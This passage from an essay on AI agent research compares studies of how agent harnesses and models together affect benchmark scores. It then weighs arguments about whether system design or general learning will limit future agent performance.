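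Only one run of each task counted, so chance explains part of these differences, but the logs also show specific causes. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually avoided this problem by setting its own time limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, including 48 with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On all three benchmarks, Kimi scored highest in a harness that the researchers assembled from the openJiuwen framework.

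The best possible versions of these harnesses might differ less, since a developer can fix a missing time limit in minutes. But the results show that an average over many models can hide a serious problem with one of them. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the ranking of four harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

Models did not always perform best in their own developer's harness. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. If training had tied these models closely to their developers' harnesses, those harnesses would probably have had a more consistent advantage.

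The table compares the designs of the five studies.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Runs per pairing | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Seven, from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5 | Three finished products | One to three | None consistently best, with gaps of up to 14 points for single models |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Stop Comparing*) | Three of similar strength | Three, from minimal to full | Two | 8.5 to 13 points |
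| Yao and colleagues | Ten | Seven finished products | One | 5 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39 for one |
| Li and colleagues | Five | Four shared and two from model developers | One | 6 to 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4 |
| Shi and colleagues | Eight, from very small to frontier | One shared and three from model developers | Three | About a fifth of the range across models |

These results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Finished harnesses already handle most of the basic problems, so switching between them usually changes little. Effects are large when a harness lacks something the model needs, when the task or the step limit leaves little room to recover from mistakes, or when a study compares the best and worst of many pairings. With only one run per pairing, the difference between the best and worst scores also overstates the true gap.

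Yao and colleagues tested whether matching harnesses to models helps in practice. They chose harnesses on one set of tasks and measured performance on another. Choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points over using a single harness for all. It changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. Both effects are far smaller than the gaps between harnesses in the original results.

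### System design or general learning?

Gu argues that once models are capable enough, further progress on long tasks will depend increasingly on the system around them. A larger context window, for example, gives the model more text but doesn't pick out the relevant part. A stronger model will still act on an outdated note unless something prompts it to check.

Gu accepts that stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but argues that an agent with access to private files and payment systems will still need something outside the model to decide what it may do and to record what it did, even if the model learns to manage context, memory and checks by itself. Training the whole agent end to end wouldn't remove this need, because the trained model would still have to act through the same permissions.

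This is a strong argument for permissions, records and ways to undo actions. It is weaker as a claim about what limits success, because a permission check may be essential even if it never helps an agent finish a task. If system design is the next bottleneck for performance, the benefit of a better harness should grow as models improve. The results on ProgramBench fit this prediction, but those on bug fixing do not.

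*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* makes the stronger claim that recovery from errors over a long task is a property of the harness and does not improve with the model. The logs that Li and colleagues examined suggest that recovery depends more evenly on both. The model itself started the response in 180 of 192 sampled failures that the agent could have acted on. The harness mainly determined whether the model received a usable error message, and a more capable model should make better use of the same message.

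*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, makes the opposing argument. Sutton argued that researchers in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helped at first, but that general methods of search and learning overtook these systems as computers became faster. For agents, this suggests that hand-written planning steps and elaborate subagent roles will lose their value as training improves.

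Several developments fit this prediction. Reasoning models now do much of the planning that older harnesses spread over many calls. Models also kept the benefit of written skills after researchers removed the skills. Guo and colleagues call this shift internalization, but they don't expect it to eliminate the harness.

Sutton's argument applies best to the parts of a harness that tell the model how to think. It applies less well to a command line, which does not tell the model how to fix a bug, or to a database of past events, which holds information that earlier training could not provide. The argument also does not favour a fixed minimal harness over one found by automatic search, since search is one of the general methods the essay recommends. On this reading, a developer should expect to delete old planning instructions with each new model, but should keep the tools, the records and the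 limits on what the agent may do.

### Do all abilities improve together?

If training raised every ability at the same rate, a better model would relieve the bottlenecks in memory, planning and tool use together. Shi and colleagues found some support for a general ability. They applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few directions that explain many scores, to the results of 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks. A single direction explained most of the variation. They then selected 12 benchmarks, and the ranking on each of the others correlated at 0.7 or more with the ranking on one of the 12.

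This pattern is strong partly because the models vary so widely. When a study includes both very small and frontier models, the frontier models will lead on almost every benchmark. Scores on some specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent and LabBench, were still hard to predict from scores on the others.

One ability can also remain a bottleneck even when it is highly correlated with another. Suppose that across three generations of models, success on single tool calls rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, while success on questions about outdated memories rises from 5% to 11% to 14%. The two success rates are perfectly correlated, but in every generation an agent that needs both abilities will fail mostly because of memory.

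Individual models do show gaps of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) rates models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-5 received 10 for mathematics but 0 for storing new long-term memories. The rating covers the model alone, and the paper treats searching an outside store as a way to mask the missing ability. In an agent, however, such a store is a normal part of the harness. More pretraining can help the model write better notes and recognise outdated ones, but as long as its weights stay fixed after release, new memories have to be stored outside them.
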